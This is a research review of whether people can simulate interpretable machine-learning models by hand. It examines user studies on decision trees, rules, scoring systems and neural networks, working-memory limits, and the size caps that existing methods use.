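Answer time alone is not a reliable guide to accuracy. In the survey, accuracy was constant across questions that people answered in less than about 10 seconds, and began to fall when answers took longer. Longer paths did not reduce accuracy in the classify task, where people were right 97.6% of the time. They tended to reduce it in the other three tasks, but not significantly. A model can therefore become slower to use before people make more mistakes with it, and a study that tests only easy questions will not show where accuracy starts to fall.

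Path length is also an imperfect measure of effort. People took longer and made more errors when checking a statement that contained a negation than when checking a positive one, and negation had a larger effect than adding leaves or lengthening the path. In the explain task, people had to click once for every level of depth, so clicking accounted for some of the extra time. None of the trees was large. Respondents rated every one as less than "difficult" on average, and Piltaver and colleagues caution against applying the results to much bigger trees.

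### Experts and students

The respondents who finished the survey were 19 data-mining experts, 26 students who had taken at least an introductory data-mining course, and seven other computing specialists. The results from those seven count only toward the overall figures.

| Task | Average time, everyone | Correct, everyone | Correct, experts | Correct, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 17.8 s | 97.6% | 99% | about 97% |
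| Explain | 27.3 s | 87.7% | 96% | 83% |
| Validate | 15.9 s | 96.0% | same as students | same as experts |
| Discover | 25.9 s | 72.8% | 89% | 64% |

Experts were only slightly better than students at classifying animals. Their median time was 13 seconds, about 2 seconds less than the students', and the best students did as well as some of the best experts. In the discover task, the time gap was still only about 3 seconds, but students gave a wrong answer more than three times as often as experts.

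Experience seems to matter most when a task requires more than following a path, although the two groups did equally well on time, accuracy and rated difficulty in the validate task, which also draws on more of the tree. Perhaps the discover task requires knowing what a tree's splits imply about the data, which data-mining experts learn and a reader can't work out through care alone. If so, training would let an auditor handle harder questions about a tree but wouldn't make them much faster at simulating it.

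These groups also differ from the people in the alien experiments. Even the students were more familiar with this kind of model than most Mechanical Turk workers, which may be one reason they classified animals with almost no errors.

### The same logic as a table, a tree or rules

People may find the same logic easier to read in some forms than in others, even at the same size. Huysmans and colleagues compared decision tables, trees and rules in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). As Piltaver and colleagues describe it, business students with no experience of these formats classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. The researchers measured accuracy, time and confidence.

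The results favoured decision tables in which each possible case matches exactly one entry. These tables are simple to search because the reader can stop at the first match. That advantage may not hold for larger models, since a table that lists every combination of ten yes-no conditions has 1,024 entries. The study also used only models with two possible outputs, and people who already know decision trees might do better with trees.

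Other comparisons favoured different formats. Lage and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Subramanian and colleagues in which users preferred trees to tables for games. They also cite a 2016 study by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which people described a model's behaviour faster and more accurately from a decision set than from a rule list. In a rule list, each rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed, so a reader has to keep the first seven rules in mind to understand the eighth. A decision set and a rule list of the same length can therefore take different amounts of work to understand.

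How a tree is drawn can matter as much as its size. Piltaver and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 means that one is much easier to understand. On average, people rated trees with four leaves 1.92 points easier than trees with ten, diagrams with coloured charts 2.31 points easier than plain text, and trees with meaningful names 1.54 points easier than trees with meaningless ones. Respondents had spent most of the survey using the coloured diagrams, which probably biased them toward that style. Still, a size limit measured with one layout may be too high for another.

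### Studies cited in favour of larger models

Lage and colleagues write that earlier studies conflict, with some finding that larger models can be more interpretable. Grouping the studies by what they varied and what they measured resolves most of this conflict.

Piltaver and colleagues cite a study by Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) for one conclusion, and other researchers cite it for the opposite. The study asked 50 students to compare pairs of models from three tree-learning and three rule-learning algorithms. The students generally found trees easier to understand than rules. *On the Understandability of Rule Learning* (Fürnkranz, 2017) lists the study as evidence against the usual assumptions about understandability, but quotes a sentence from it stating that understandability is, at least in some cases, "negatively correlated with the complexity, or the size, of a model".

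On that wording, larger models were harder to understand, so Piltaver and colleagues are right about the direction, but the evidence is weak. Allahyari and Lavesson claim the correlation only for at least one of their two data sets. Their models also came from different algorithms, so size varied along with the form of the model, and the study measured opinions, not whether anyone could use the models.

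Kulesza and colleagues (2013) found that giving people more information helped, but they varied the explanation, not the model. In a qualitative study of a recommendation system, they changed how sound the explanations were (whether everything in them was true of the system) and how complete they were (how much of the system they covered). Completeness mattered more than soundness in helping participants understand accurately how the system worked, and participants thought more complete explanations were worth the effort of reading.

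This is compatible with the slopes from the alien experiments. If a system has ten rules, an explanation that shows only two of them is quick to read, but people can't use it to predict the cases that the other eight cover. Replacing the system with one that has only two rules avoids that problem. A size limit should therefore apply to the model itself, not just to its explanation.

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* reports a crowdsourced experiment that found no strong preference for simple rules and a weak preference for longer ones in some domains. A longer rule can seem more convincing because it gives more reasons for its conclusion, but it still takes more time to apply, so ratings from people who have not tried to use a model are a poor basis for a size limit. In the alien experiments, people rated the rules just after using them, and they rated longer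 sets as harder. The effect was small. Each extra line raised the difficulty rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while asking a counterfactual question instead of a simulation question raised it by a full point. Lage and colleagues warn that even this small effect may partly reflect pay, since workers who finish sooner earn more per hour.

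## How many steps can a person carry out, and what sets the limit?

The apartment, alien and animal experiments each varied the size of one kind of model. Comparing different kinds requires a common unit of work. An obvious candidate is the operation count, the number of steps a model takes on one input. Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2019) tested this unit in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* by having 1,000 people run a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear model that turns its sum into a probability) and a small neural network by hand.

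### Three models on a worksheet

The participants came from Prolific, a site for paid online studies, and earned a flat $3.50. The researchers made up the data, so nobody could answer from general knowledge. Each input was a list of two, four or eight whole numbers, and the model's output was yes or no. Each participant saw one model of each type. For each model, they worked out the output for one input, then for the same input with one number changed, which is a form of counterfactual simulation. The researchers balanced the inputs so that participants would be right half the time if they guessed or if they assumed the change made no difference.

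People received the tree as a diagram. For the other two models, they filled in a worksheet that had a blank for every product and total and included instructions on what to type into Google for the final conversion. The table shows the network's calculation for the inputs a = −85 and b = −17.

| Unit | Calculation | Sum | Passed on (0 if negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | a × −2.42 + b × 0.0 + 0.84 | 206.54 | 206.54 |
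| g | a × −0.21 + b × 0.05 − 0.58 | 16.42 | 16.42 |
| h | a × 1.32 + b × 0.06 + 0.31 | −112.91 | 0 |
| j | f × 0.0 + g × 0.0 + h × 0.0 − 0.83 | −0.83 | 0 |
| k | f × −1.02 + g × −0.89 + h × 0.81 + 4.09 | −221.19 | 0 |
| l | f × −0.39 + g × −0.23 + h × 0.31 − 0.73 | −85.06 | 0 |
| Output | j × 0.0 + k × 2.0 + l × 0.57 − 4.78 | −4.78 | −4.78 |

The conversion turns −4.78 into a probability of about 0.01. That is below 0.5, so the answer is no.

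The text of the paper describes a network with one hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the output) of three units. The worksheet shows two hidden layers, with units f to h and j to l, and its arithmetic is correct through both. The worksheet is probably the better guide, because participants used it. If each multiplication, addition and check for a negative sum counts as one step, the network above takes 42 steps before the conversion, but would take 21 with a single hidden layer. With eight inputs, the counts are 78 for two hidden layers and 57 for one. The logistic regressions take 4, 8 or 16 steps, depending on the number of inputs.

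### How many people really simulated the models

The researchers analysed only the 930 people who got a simple addition right and said they had answered as well as they could. Judging by emails from participants, many of those who said they had not done their best had worked hard but lacked confidence. Leaving them out may make the results look slightly better than they should.

Raw accuracy on a yes-no question overstates how many people can simulate the model, because someone who guesses is right half the time. Suppose a share s of people can simulate the model and always answer correctly, while the rest guess and are right with probability g. The share of correct answers is then a = s + (1 − s)g, so s = (a − g)/(1 − g). For the trees, a is 717/930, or 0.771, and g is 0.5, so s is 0.54.

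| Model | Right, original input | Right, altered input | Corrected, original | Corrected, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 54% | 55% |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 27% | 25% |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 20% | 7% |

By this estimate, only about half of the participants could run the tree, about a quarter could run the logistic regression, and a fifth could run the network. Friedler and colleagues concluded that all three models were simulatable, but they tested only whether people did better than a coin flip, and an auditor needs a much higher standard.

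The corrected figures are rough. The published confidence intervals for the share, which allow for 28 comparisons, are 46–62% for trees, 18–38% for logistic regressions and 10–30% for networks. Chance could explain the gap between the logistic regression and the network on the original input, but not the tree's lead over both.

The formula also assumes that anyone who makes a mistake still has a 50% chance of getting the right answer, which is not true of some mistakes. Someone who drops the minus sign in the conversion step, 1/(1 + 2.7^(−total)), gets the opposite answer every time, which lowers the estimate of s. A small error in one product usually leaves the sign of the total unchanged, so someone who makes one still counts as having simulated the model.

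The counts of people who got both questions right show the same problem. They were 594 for the tree, 425 for the logistic regression and 337 for the network. Someone guessing would get both right a quarter of the time, so the formula with g = 0.25 gives 52%, 28% and 15%. The network's 15% is impossible if only 7% could handle the altered input, so either chance distorted these numbers or people's guesses on the two questions were related.

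Even the tree result is low compared with the 97.6% accuracy in the animal-tree study by Piltaver and colleagues, where the trees were small and familiar and most respondents had some training. Friedler and colleagues did not limit the depth of their trees, and the tests often involved negative numbers, which are easy to compare incorrectly (for example, −80 and −64).

Changing the input reduced people's accuracy only for the network. In a logistic regression, the total changes by the weight times the change in the input, so the update takes about two steps regardless of the number of inputs. In the network above, changing one input affects f, g and h, and through them everything else. A reader without a shortcut has to redo 39 of the 42 steps, and in this part of the study people could see their old answers on the worksheet but had no step-by-step blanks to fill in again.

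Sometimes there is a shortcut. In the example above, lowering a from −85 to −89 makes f and g larger, which pushes k and l further below zero, so the output can't change. Seeing this requires understanding how the units fit together, and the accuracy figures suggest that few participants did.

### Counting operations

To put all the models on one scale, Friedler and colleagues rewrote their prediction code in plain Python and counted the arithmetic and logical operations as it ran. Each test in a tree takes three operations, because the program fetches a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf, and makes the comparison. The leaf at the end takes two more. A path of d tests takes 3d + 2 operations, or 17 for five tests and 32 for ten.

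Time rose with the operation count, as the researchers had predicted, and some recorded times were over 30 minutes. Average pay was $6.37 an hour, which implies that a typical session took about 33 minutes, or five to six minutes for each of the six questions.

Decision trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose. The abstract reports the decline without this qualification, but the results show no clear trend for logistic regressions or neural networks. Slack, Friedler and colleagues tentatively suggest that people may no longer manage both tasks beyond about 100 operations. They left this figure out of a shorter workshop version with the same title.

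The 100-operation mark is weak evidence for a size budget. Only networks were that large, and they also required people to carry results between several worksheet pages, so the study can't separate the effect of 100 operations from the effect of being a network. The operation counts for logistic regressions and networks did not overlap. Within each of these two types, the count was the same for every input to a given model, so there are at most four different counts per type to show a trend.

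The work a person does per operation also differs between models. A tree path of 32 tests takes 98 operations, just under the mark, but a reader sees at a glance whether a box is a leaf and has only 32 comparisons to make. In the network, one operation may be multiplying 206.54 by −1.02. A budget in raw operations would therefore be too strict for trees relative to networks. It may also be too generous overall, since only about a quarter of people managed logistic regressions that take at most 16 steps and a conversion.

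The operation count may still work for comparing two models of the same type. Among trees, where all the operations are similar, it rises in step with path length, and both time and accuracy varied with it, though counting the tests would be just as informative.

### What people can hold in their heads

The worksheets stored every intermediate result, so forgetting can't explain most of the failures. Without paper, the main constraint becomes working memory, which holds information for a few seconds while a person uses it. Miller (1956) made its limits famous in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, which noted that people can repeat back about seven digits. The number seven also turned up in tasks such as judging the loudness of a tone, but Miller suspected that this was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". A designer who cites this paper to cap a model at seven rules is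 therefore relying on a number that Miller did not treat as a law.

Later estimates are lower. Nelson Cowan's 2001 review put the capacity at about four chunks, give or take one, when people can't rehearse or regroup the items. A chunk is a group of items that a person handles as one unit.

In *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021) measured the limit in a task much closer to simulating a model. They ran four small experiments in which people who knew some Python worked out the results of short programs without notes. In the simplest, 15 people saw ten pairs such as "x = 4" for two seconds each and then had to give the value for every letter. They recalled 6.5 values on average, or 7.2 when common nouns replaced the letters. People varied widely, and five of the 15 averaged at least nine in both versions.

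In another experiment, people saw a program one line at a time and could not look back. Each line defined a new variable by adding or subtracting earlier ones, so line eight might require two of the seven values so far. The trial ended at the first wrong answer. The 14 people in the analysis reached line 7.9 on average, with a perfect run through all 11 lines counting as 12. That is about seven correct steps, each a single small addition or subtraction, and it is the closest thing to a measured step limit for unaided simulation. The limit applies when every earlier result might be needed again. A person could keep a running total for more steps, because that requires remembering only one result at a time.

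Crichton and colleagues classed 53 of the 101 mistakes as swaps, in which a person used the wrong variable's value, and 48 as calculation errors. The typical calculation error came at line three or four and the typical swap at line seven. This fits the idea that memory fails as people have more values to remember, but the method exaggerates the pattern. A mistake counts as a swap if mixing up earlier variables could have produced it, and late in a program there are so many variables that an arithmetic error will often match some mix-up by coincidence.

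Crichton and colleagues also cite two older findings about mental arithmetic. Graham Hitch proposed in 1978 that the chance of forgetting an intermediate result rises steeply with the number of calculations done since. In 1990, Campbell and Charness taught people an eight-step method for squaring two-digit numbers, which for 23 amounts to 26 × 20 + 3² = 529. Most errors came from using one intermediate result in place of another. The demand on memory therefore depends on how many results a reader must keep and for how long, which can differ between procedures with the same number of steps.

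The order in which people trace a program also matters. When people had the whole program but could see it unblurred only where they pointed the mouse, they started at the top in about half of the attempts. In the other half, they started at the last line and worked back through the lines it depended on. Working backwards led people to revisit each line 1.4 more times on average. A reader who starts from a model's output has to remember both the partial results and what each one was for. The disadvantage of working backwards disappeared when the researchers split the program into separate functions, perhaps because people could no longer tell which part came first.

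A different limit applies to relationships that a person can't break into steps. In 2005, Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people to interpret graphs in which the effect of each variable depended on all the others. People did worse with four variables than with three, and no better than chance with five. Forward simulation mostly avoids this limit, because each step involves only two or three quantities. The limit matters more to an auditor who wants to know how a model behaves in general. In a tree where the effect of income depends on the deposit, the payment history, the applicant's age and the loan's length, most people could follow any one path, but few could grasp the whole pattern at once.

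### What paper changes

Writing down each result removes most of the load on memory. Xie, Nelson and Ko (2018) tested this with 24 beginners in *An Explicit Strategy to Scaffold Novice Program Tracing*. They spent five to ten minutes teaching 13 of them to trace a program line by line and keep a table of each variable's current value, crossing out old values as they changed. The other 11 used their own methods. The trained group averaged 30.0 points out of 36 and the others 24.6, a gap of 15 percentage points.

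The clearest gain came on a problem with several variables and nested conditions, which is much like following a decision tree while its inputs change. Eleven of the 13 trained students got full marks on it. With so few students, the evidence is modest (p = 0.049 on a one-sided test). The training also combined working in order with writing values down, so either could have caused the improvement.

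In *Using Tracing and Sketching to Solve Programming Problems*, Cunningham, Blanchard and colleagues examined what 65 students wrote on scratch paper, without being told to, while answering five questions about what a piece of code does. Students were right 82% of the time when they had written out the changing values of a variable and 61% when they had written nothing. An earlier study at several universities found 75% and 50%. These gaps probably overstate the benefit of paper, because careful students may be more likely to write things down. Students who began a trace but left it incomplete did about as badly as those who wrote nothing. If that reflects a real effect, an auditor's worksheet should have a space for every intermediate result, as Friedler and colleagues' did.

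Their participants still did badly, which shows how the limit changes once people have paper. If each result is written down, working memory doesn't stop a person from doing a thousand steps. The remaining limits are time, patience and the risk of a slip at each step, which adds up over a long calculation. These limits are softer than the limit on memory and depend on pay, training and whether anyone checks the work.

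### Bigger steps

People can also do more by making each step larger. Miller argued that they get around the limits on memory by recoding, or regrouping items into fewer units that each hold more information.

The four-NAND circuit from earlier, which outputs 1 exactly when its two inputs differ, shows how many steps this could save. If a designer chains ten copies, each comparing the previous result with one new input, a reader who works gate by gate needs 40 steps. A reader who recognizes each group of four gates as a test of whether two inputs differ needs ten. A reader who realizes that the whole chain tests whether an odd number of its 11 inputs are 1 can count the ones.

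The saving depends on the person already knowing the unit, as the named concepts in the alien experiments showed. A designer would therefore have to test which units a particular group of auditors recognizes. Training the auditors could raise the size budget without changing the model, provided the same units keep coming back.

### The steps people leave out

People often don't try to carry out every step, although this discussion has so far assumed that they do. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied what people do instead in *Rules or Weights?* and built a computer model of it called CoXAM.

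In an initial study, 24 students thought aloud while predicting a small neural network's yes-no answers, with help from either a decision tree or a linear model that imitated the network. With the tree, students followed the path from test to test. With the linear model, few did the whole sum. Some multiplied roughly and ignored the small terms, and one looked mainly at two of the six attributes and the constant. Others did no arithmetic and formed an impression from the signs of the weights and from bars showing whether each value was high or low. To change an answer, some students worked out the change needed, while others pushed a value past one of the tree's thresholds or repeated an edit from an earlier case.

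The main study had 340 participants, after another 300 were excluded by a comprehension test. Each made 40 predictions and then 40 attempts to reverse the network's answer by changing one attribute. (The paper reports 27,600 trials in total, but 340 people with 80 trials each makes 27,200.) One group was given rules as a tree, another was given weights as a linear model, and a third was given a mixture. Participants could see the explanation in half of the trials and had to rely on memory in the rest. The data described either wines or mushrooms, with neutral labels for the two answers.

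| Task | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predict, mushrooms, explanation visible | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predict, wine, explanation hidden | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Reverse the answer, wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

People predicted the mushroom network's output better with a tree of rules than with weights while they could see them, but the tree was harder to remember. Hiding the tree reduced accuracy by 15 points for mushrooms and 11 for wine, while hiding the weights made no significant difference. This may be because people with weights relied on a general impression of what matters, which they could keep in mind, whereas following a tree from memory requires remembering the exact attribute and threshold at each point.

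The explanations agreed with the network in only 90% of cases, so a person who followed one perfectly would score 90%. With this ceiling, the correction for guessing becomes s = (a − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5). By this measure, people did as well with the visible mushroom tree as if 72% of them had followed it perfectly and the rest had guessed. For the visible mushroom weights, the figure was 39%. The trees were only two or three tests deep, so the 28% shortfall with the mushroom tree arose within three comparisons. Inattention over 80 trials, or people trusting their own impressions, is a more likely cause than a limit on the number of steps.

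Bin Rawshan and colleagues also varied size, using trees of depth two or three and linear models with three or six weights. Size had no significant effect. In the apartment experiments, error was twice as high with eight visible coefficients as with two. The wider range of sizes may explain part of this difference, and so may the type of answer. Every term changes an apartment's price, but a yes-no answer depends only on whether the total is above or below zero, which two or three large terms often settle. A person can therefore skip the smaller terms and need far fewer steps than the model's operation count. This shortcut is unreliable when the total is near zero, so an auditor can't depend on it to check borderline decisions. One student found the sum too hard to judge in such cases.

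### A model of the person

CoXAM represents these habits in three parts, the first of which is memory. Each weight or threshold has an activation that depends on how often and how recently the person used it. The activation is the logarithm of the sum of 1/√t over all past uses, where t is the number of seconds since each use, minus a penalty for a poor match, plus random noise. Before the penalty and noise, a weight used once, 100 seconds ago, scores −2.3, and a second use 25 seconds ago would raise that to −1.2. The simulated person recalls the item only if its activation exceeds a cutoff.

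The person then makes a decision. For a linear model, the strength of the evidence is the absolute value of the total divided by the sum of the absolute values of its terms. Contributions of +5, +3 and −1 give 7/9, or 0.78, while +5, −4 and −0.5 give only 0.05. The chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + exp(−2ae/ν²)), where e is the strength of the evidence, a is effort and ν is mental noise. With effort and noise both set to 1, the chance is 83% in the first example and 53% in the second. Close cases like the second also take longer to decide.

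CoXAM's simulated person picks a strategy by weighing the chance of being right against the time it takes, counting one second for each item read and two seconds for each calculation. If time is given more weight, the simulated person looks at fewer attributes.

After the researchers fitted three settings to each participant, CoXAM's average prediction accuracy across 12 conditions was typically within two percentage points of people's. The fit used the same answers that the model then reproduced, so the close match is limited evidence that the model can predict people's answers. When the task was to reverse an answer, the typical gap was 5.5 points. The simulations suggest that rough arithmetic did no better than guessing on the wine data, where the numbers were large, while general impressions were right 73% of the time. This may explain why some people do worse when they try to calculate,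 but nobody observed which strategy each participant used on each trial.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues propose that designers use CoXAM to find the number of attributes at which an explanation becomes too much for its users, but it can't yet do this for trees. It measures the evidence from a tree by adding up how far each value on the path lies from its threshold, so an extra test can only increase the evidence. It therefore predicts that, for a given amount of effort, people who can see the tree will be at least as accurate on a longer path, whereas Friedler and colleagues found that they were less accurate. CoXAM penalizes length only through reading time, and it assumes one second per item.

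## How do existing methods choose their size limits, and were the limits tested on people?

Designers of readable models limit size in two ways. They can set a hard cap, which excludes any model above a certain size, such as a tree deeper than four tests or a formula with more than five features. Or they can add a size penalty to the loss, which measures the model's errors, so that training minimizes loss + λ × size. Here λ is the amount each part adds to the penalty.

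Suppose a tree with four leaves gets 12% of cases wrong and a tree with ten leaves gets 8% wrong. If each leaf adds a penalty of 0.01, the totals are 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16 and 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18, so training selects the smaller tree. If each leaf adds 0.005, the totals are 0.14 and 0.13, so training selects the larger one. The penalty sets how much error each additional leaf must remove, so the size of the resulting tree depends on the data.

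*Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification* (Ustun, Tracà and Rudin, 2013) uses penalties for desirable qualities and constraints for strictly necessary ones. By that reasoning, a limit meant to keep a model small enough for a person to simulate should be a constraint, because a person's ability to simulate a model doesn't increase when the data are harder to fit.

### Scoring systems

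A scoring system is a linear model with small whole-number weights that a person can add up by hand. Doctors use many of them. For example, a panel of experts wrote CHADS2 to assess stroke risk. It gives one point each for heart failure, hypertension, diabetes and an age of at least 75, and two points for an earlier stroke. A total of 3 means a stroke risk of 5.9%.

*Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (Ustun and Rudin, 2015) describes SLIM, a method that learns scoring systems from data. SLIM typically restricts the weights to whole numbers from −10 to 10, and it minimizes the share of wrong answers plus a penalty, C0, for each feature. C0 is the most training accuracy that SLIM will give up to remove a feature. If C0 is 0.01, a feature stays only if it adds at least one percentage point of training accuracy. This is a loose limit on its own, since it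 guarantees only that the score has no more than 1/0.01 = 100 features. Designers can also cap the number of features directly.

In a project with the sleep laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital, physicians asked for a model that used at most five of 33 features, so that other physicians could understand it quickly. From 1,922 patient records, SLIM produced a score for sleep apnea with 4 points for an age of at least 60, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, another 2 for an index of at least 40, and −6 for being female. A total above 1 predicts apnea. For example, a 65-year-old woman with an index of 32 and no hypertension scores 4 + 2 − 6 = 0, so the model does not predict apnea.

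Ustun and Rudin also cite Miller's "seven plus or minus two" to support short scores, although Miller did not treat that number as a law. The physicians' request is a better reason, but it is an opinion about what colleagues can handle rather than a measurement.

The paper does contain an accidental check of whether people could work with the whole model. The physicians summarized the score as a rule, which for women predicts apnea if the index is at least 40 and the patient either is at least 60 or has hypertension. But a woman of 65 with hypertension and an index of 25 scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, so the score predicts apnea and the summary doesn't. The correct rule for women is any two of the three conditions. This is one anecdote and may be a writing error, but the published description of the whole model was wrong for a common kind of patient, even though everyone involved could presumably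 add five numbers.

### Rule sets and optimal trees

In 2016, Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced interpretable decision sets, which keep down the number of cases to which more than one rule applies. This probably helps readers, who can stop at the first match if no rules overlap. But it doesn't limit size, since a thousand rules can avoid overlapping as easily as ten. Their user study compared decision sets with rule lists but didn't establish how many rules people can manage.

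Decision trees are usually limited by depth or by the number of nodes (tests and leaves). Older algorithms greedily choose the best first test, then the best test for each branch, without revisiting earlier choices. Newer ones search for the most accurate tree within a size limit. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches on 180 data sets and reviews how designers set the limit.

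Much of the pressure towards small trees comes from computing time, which for the fastest optimal methods grows exponentially with the number of features and the maximum tree size. An influential study from 2017 had to confine most of its analysis to data sets of 100 examples or trees of depth two. Later comparisons commonly go up to depth four. Designers also choose the depth or number of nodes that gives the best predictions on held-out data, and neither practice involves people reading the trees.

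These caps happen to be close to sizes that have been tested on people. A tree of depth four has at most 16 leaves, and the trees in the animal study by Piltaver and colleagues had up to 11. Van der Linden and colleagues also found that the common tuning methods produce trees of different sizes but differ little in accuracy, so a designer could often choose the method that gives the smallest tree and lose almost no accuracy.

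### Networks trained to resemble small trees

In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) apply a penalty to neural networks, which have no rules or leaves to count. During training, they repeatedly fit a decision tree that imitates the network's yes-no answers. They add λ times the tree's average path length, which is the average number of tests it applies to an example, to the loss. Training requires calculating how small changes to the network's weights would change this total, which tree-fitting doesn't allow. They therefore train a second, smaller network to estimate the average path length from the first network's weights.

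"Beyond Sparsity: Tree Regularization of Deep Models for Interpretability" penalizes average path length because it counts the true-or-false steps in a prediction. The paper argues that penalizing the number of nodes could rule out accurate trees that are short for most cases and long for a few outliers. An average hides those outliers, though. If 90% of patients have a path of 5 tests and 10% have a path of 100, the average is only 14.5, but anyone checking one of the unusual patients must work through 100 tests.

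Wu and colleagues describe their trees as small enough to simulate by hand, with an average path of 25 tests or fewer. They give no source for that number. Their evidence from people comes from conversations with clinicians. A sepsis specialist found the choice of features for predicting mechanical ventilation sensible, and noticed that the tree for predicting deaths in hospital gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk. These conversations suggest that the trees are worth reading, but they did not test whether anyone can simulate them by hand. A path of 25 tests takes 77 operations by the count that Friedler and colleagues used. In Friedler and colleagues' study, 77% of participants worked out a decision tree's output correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and accuracy fell as the number of operations rose.

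The size limit also applies to the tree that imitates the network, not to the network itself. In the medical tasks, the tree and the network agreed on 81% to 93% of test cases, with the lowest agreement for deaths in hospital. Someone who followed the tree for hospital deaths perfectly would mispredict the network's output for almost one patient in five.

Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) try to narrow this gap in a longer paper, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*. They divide the inputs into regions that experts already think about separately, such as surgical and non-surgical patients, and fit one tree to each. They penalize only the region with the longest average path, because when they penalized the sum of the average paths, training could make one region trivially simple and leave another complicated. The method suits someone checking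 a single patient, who needs only one tree. For someone auditing the whole model, the penalty is a component constraint, because it doesn't limit the number of regions.

### Recent models with many small rules

Billa and colleagues ran more than 700,000 training runs in their 2026 comparison of interpretable methods, far too many for user studies. They used sparsity and tree size as proxies for interpretability because, they argue, human evaluation is subjective. They acknowledge that interpretability is not directly comparable across model classes, so readers may have to do very different amounts of work under a cap on a tree's depth than under a cap on a formula's coefficients.

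*Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) counts the conditions a person must read to check the whole model separately from those needed for one prediction. It contrasts auditable models with boosted trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones. With 200 trees of depth four, one prediction can take 800 tests. In RuleFit, which extracts rules from such trees and adds up their weights, 10 to 20 rules often apply at once, sometimes with weights of opposite signs.

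Krishnamoorthy's method caps the number of trees, their depth and their leaves, and allows each original variable in only one tree. Across 12 medical data sets, its models had 9 to 87 times fewer conditions than those built by XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program. Whether that reduction is enough depends on the size of the original model. For example, a full tree of depth four has 16 paths with four conditions each, so 200 such trees contain 12,800 conditions. The same reduction would leave between about 150 and 1,400.

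The count can also overstate the effort of reading a model. An additive model of breast-cancer data has a count of more than 12,000 units because the program stores each feature's curve as many small steps. A person looking at the curve on a chart doesn't read it step by step. Krishnamoorthy evaluates the method on accuracy and on these counts, so how well the counts track human effort remains unknown.

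In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) built a neural network for tabular data whose output is a weighted sum of learned features. An algorithm then looks for a short rule to describe each feature. They call the model fully interpretable and point out that each rule is simple, with about two conditions on average. The last column below is approximate because it multiplies the averages they report.

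| Data | Active rules per prediction | Conditions per rule | Conditions to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 3.3 | 3.0 | 10 |
| Credit | 19 | 2.9 | 55 |
| Forest cover | 115 | 2.2 | 250 |

The credit model's figure of 19 active features resulted from training, which penalizes active features but doesn't cap them. Nobody chose it as a number that people can handle. Someone simulating the model would also have to check the other 38 of its 57 features to learn that they are inactive.

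Even then, the answer could be wrong, because the rules describe the features incompletely. In a model of census data, one rule covers 76% of the examples that strongly activate its feature and another covers only 24%. The argument from short rules again relies on the component constraint, and the forest-cover model shows that this constraint does little to limit the size of the whole model.

Concept bottleneck models, a type of image classifier, have a similar problem. They score a picture on named concepts, such as "striped", and then add up the weighted scores. *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) reports that versions that take their concepts from large vision-language models typically use thousands, whereas a 2023 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues found that users prefer a handful per explanation. The second figure is one of the few here that came from users, though it reflects what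 they prefer rather than how well they perform.

Panousis and Marcos propose a score for these models that combines accuracy, the correctness of the active concepts and the share of concepts that are inactive. They report that this score matches people's trust better than standard measures do. The share of inactive concepts is unsuitable as a size limit because it doesn't limit how many concepts a reader must consider. When 95% are inactive, a reader has five to consider if the model has 100 concepts, but 100 if it has 2,000.

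### Letting people choose the model

Designers could instead test models on readers during training. Lage, Ross and colleagues tried this with decision trees in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018). For each data set, they trained 500 trees with varied settings. They kept trees that were more than 95% accurate at telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, or more than 80% accurate at predicting income from census data. They then searched for the tree whose output people could work out fastest.

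Testing every tree would have taken too long, so a statistical model estimated the response time for each untested tree from the results for similar ones. In each round, the experimenters tested the tree with the lowest estimate after subtracting a margin for uncertainty. This favours trees with low estimated times and trees with uncertain estimates. Each of the ten rounds was an eight-question quiz, which nine machine-learning researchers took for the mushroom data and seven took for the census data.

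Response times fell over the rounds in both experiments. Practice explains little of this, since one person who took the same quiz ten times became only about two seconds faster. The search ended on a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths for the mushroom data, and on one with the fewest features for the census data. Lage and colleagues conclude that different measures of size matter for different data. If so, no single count can set the size limit for every dataset.

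The evidence for that is thin. So few people took part that none of the differences was statistically significant, and a search that tests ten trees could end with different ones by chance. A pilot on Mechanical Turk had more people, but their times varied so much that it could easily have missed a difference of five seconds. The 33 people who used a tree with medium-length paths averaged 31.6 seconds per question, and the 24 who used one with long paths averaged 30.9. A full search with groups of that size would have cost about $1,000.

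The method also ranks models without finding a limit. Accuracy was above 85% throughout, so the search never reached a tree size at which people failed. The researchers also set depth caps in advance without testing them. They allowed no tree deeper than seven tests, and for neural networks, which they studied only in simulations, they assumed that an imitation tree deeper than ten would not be interpretable.

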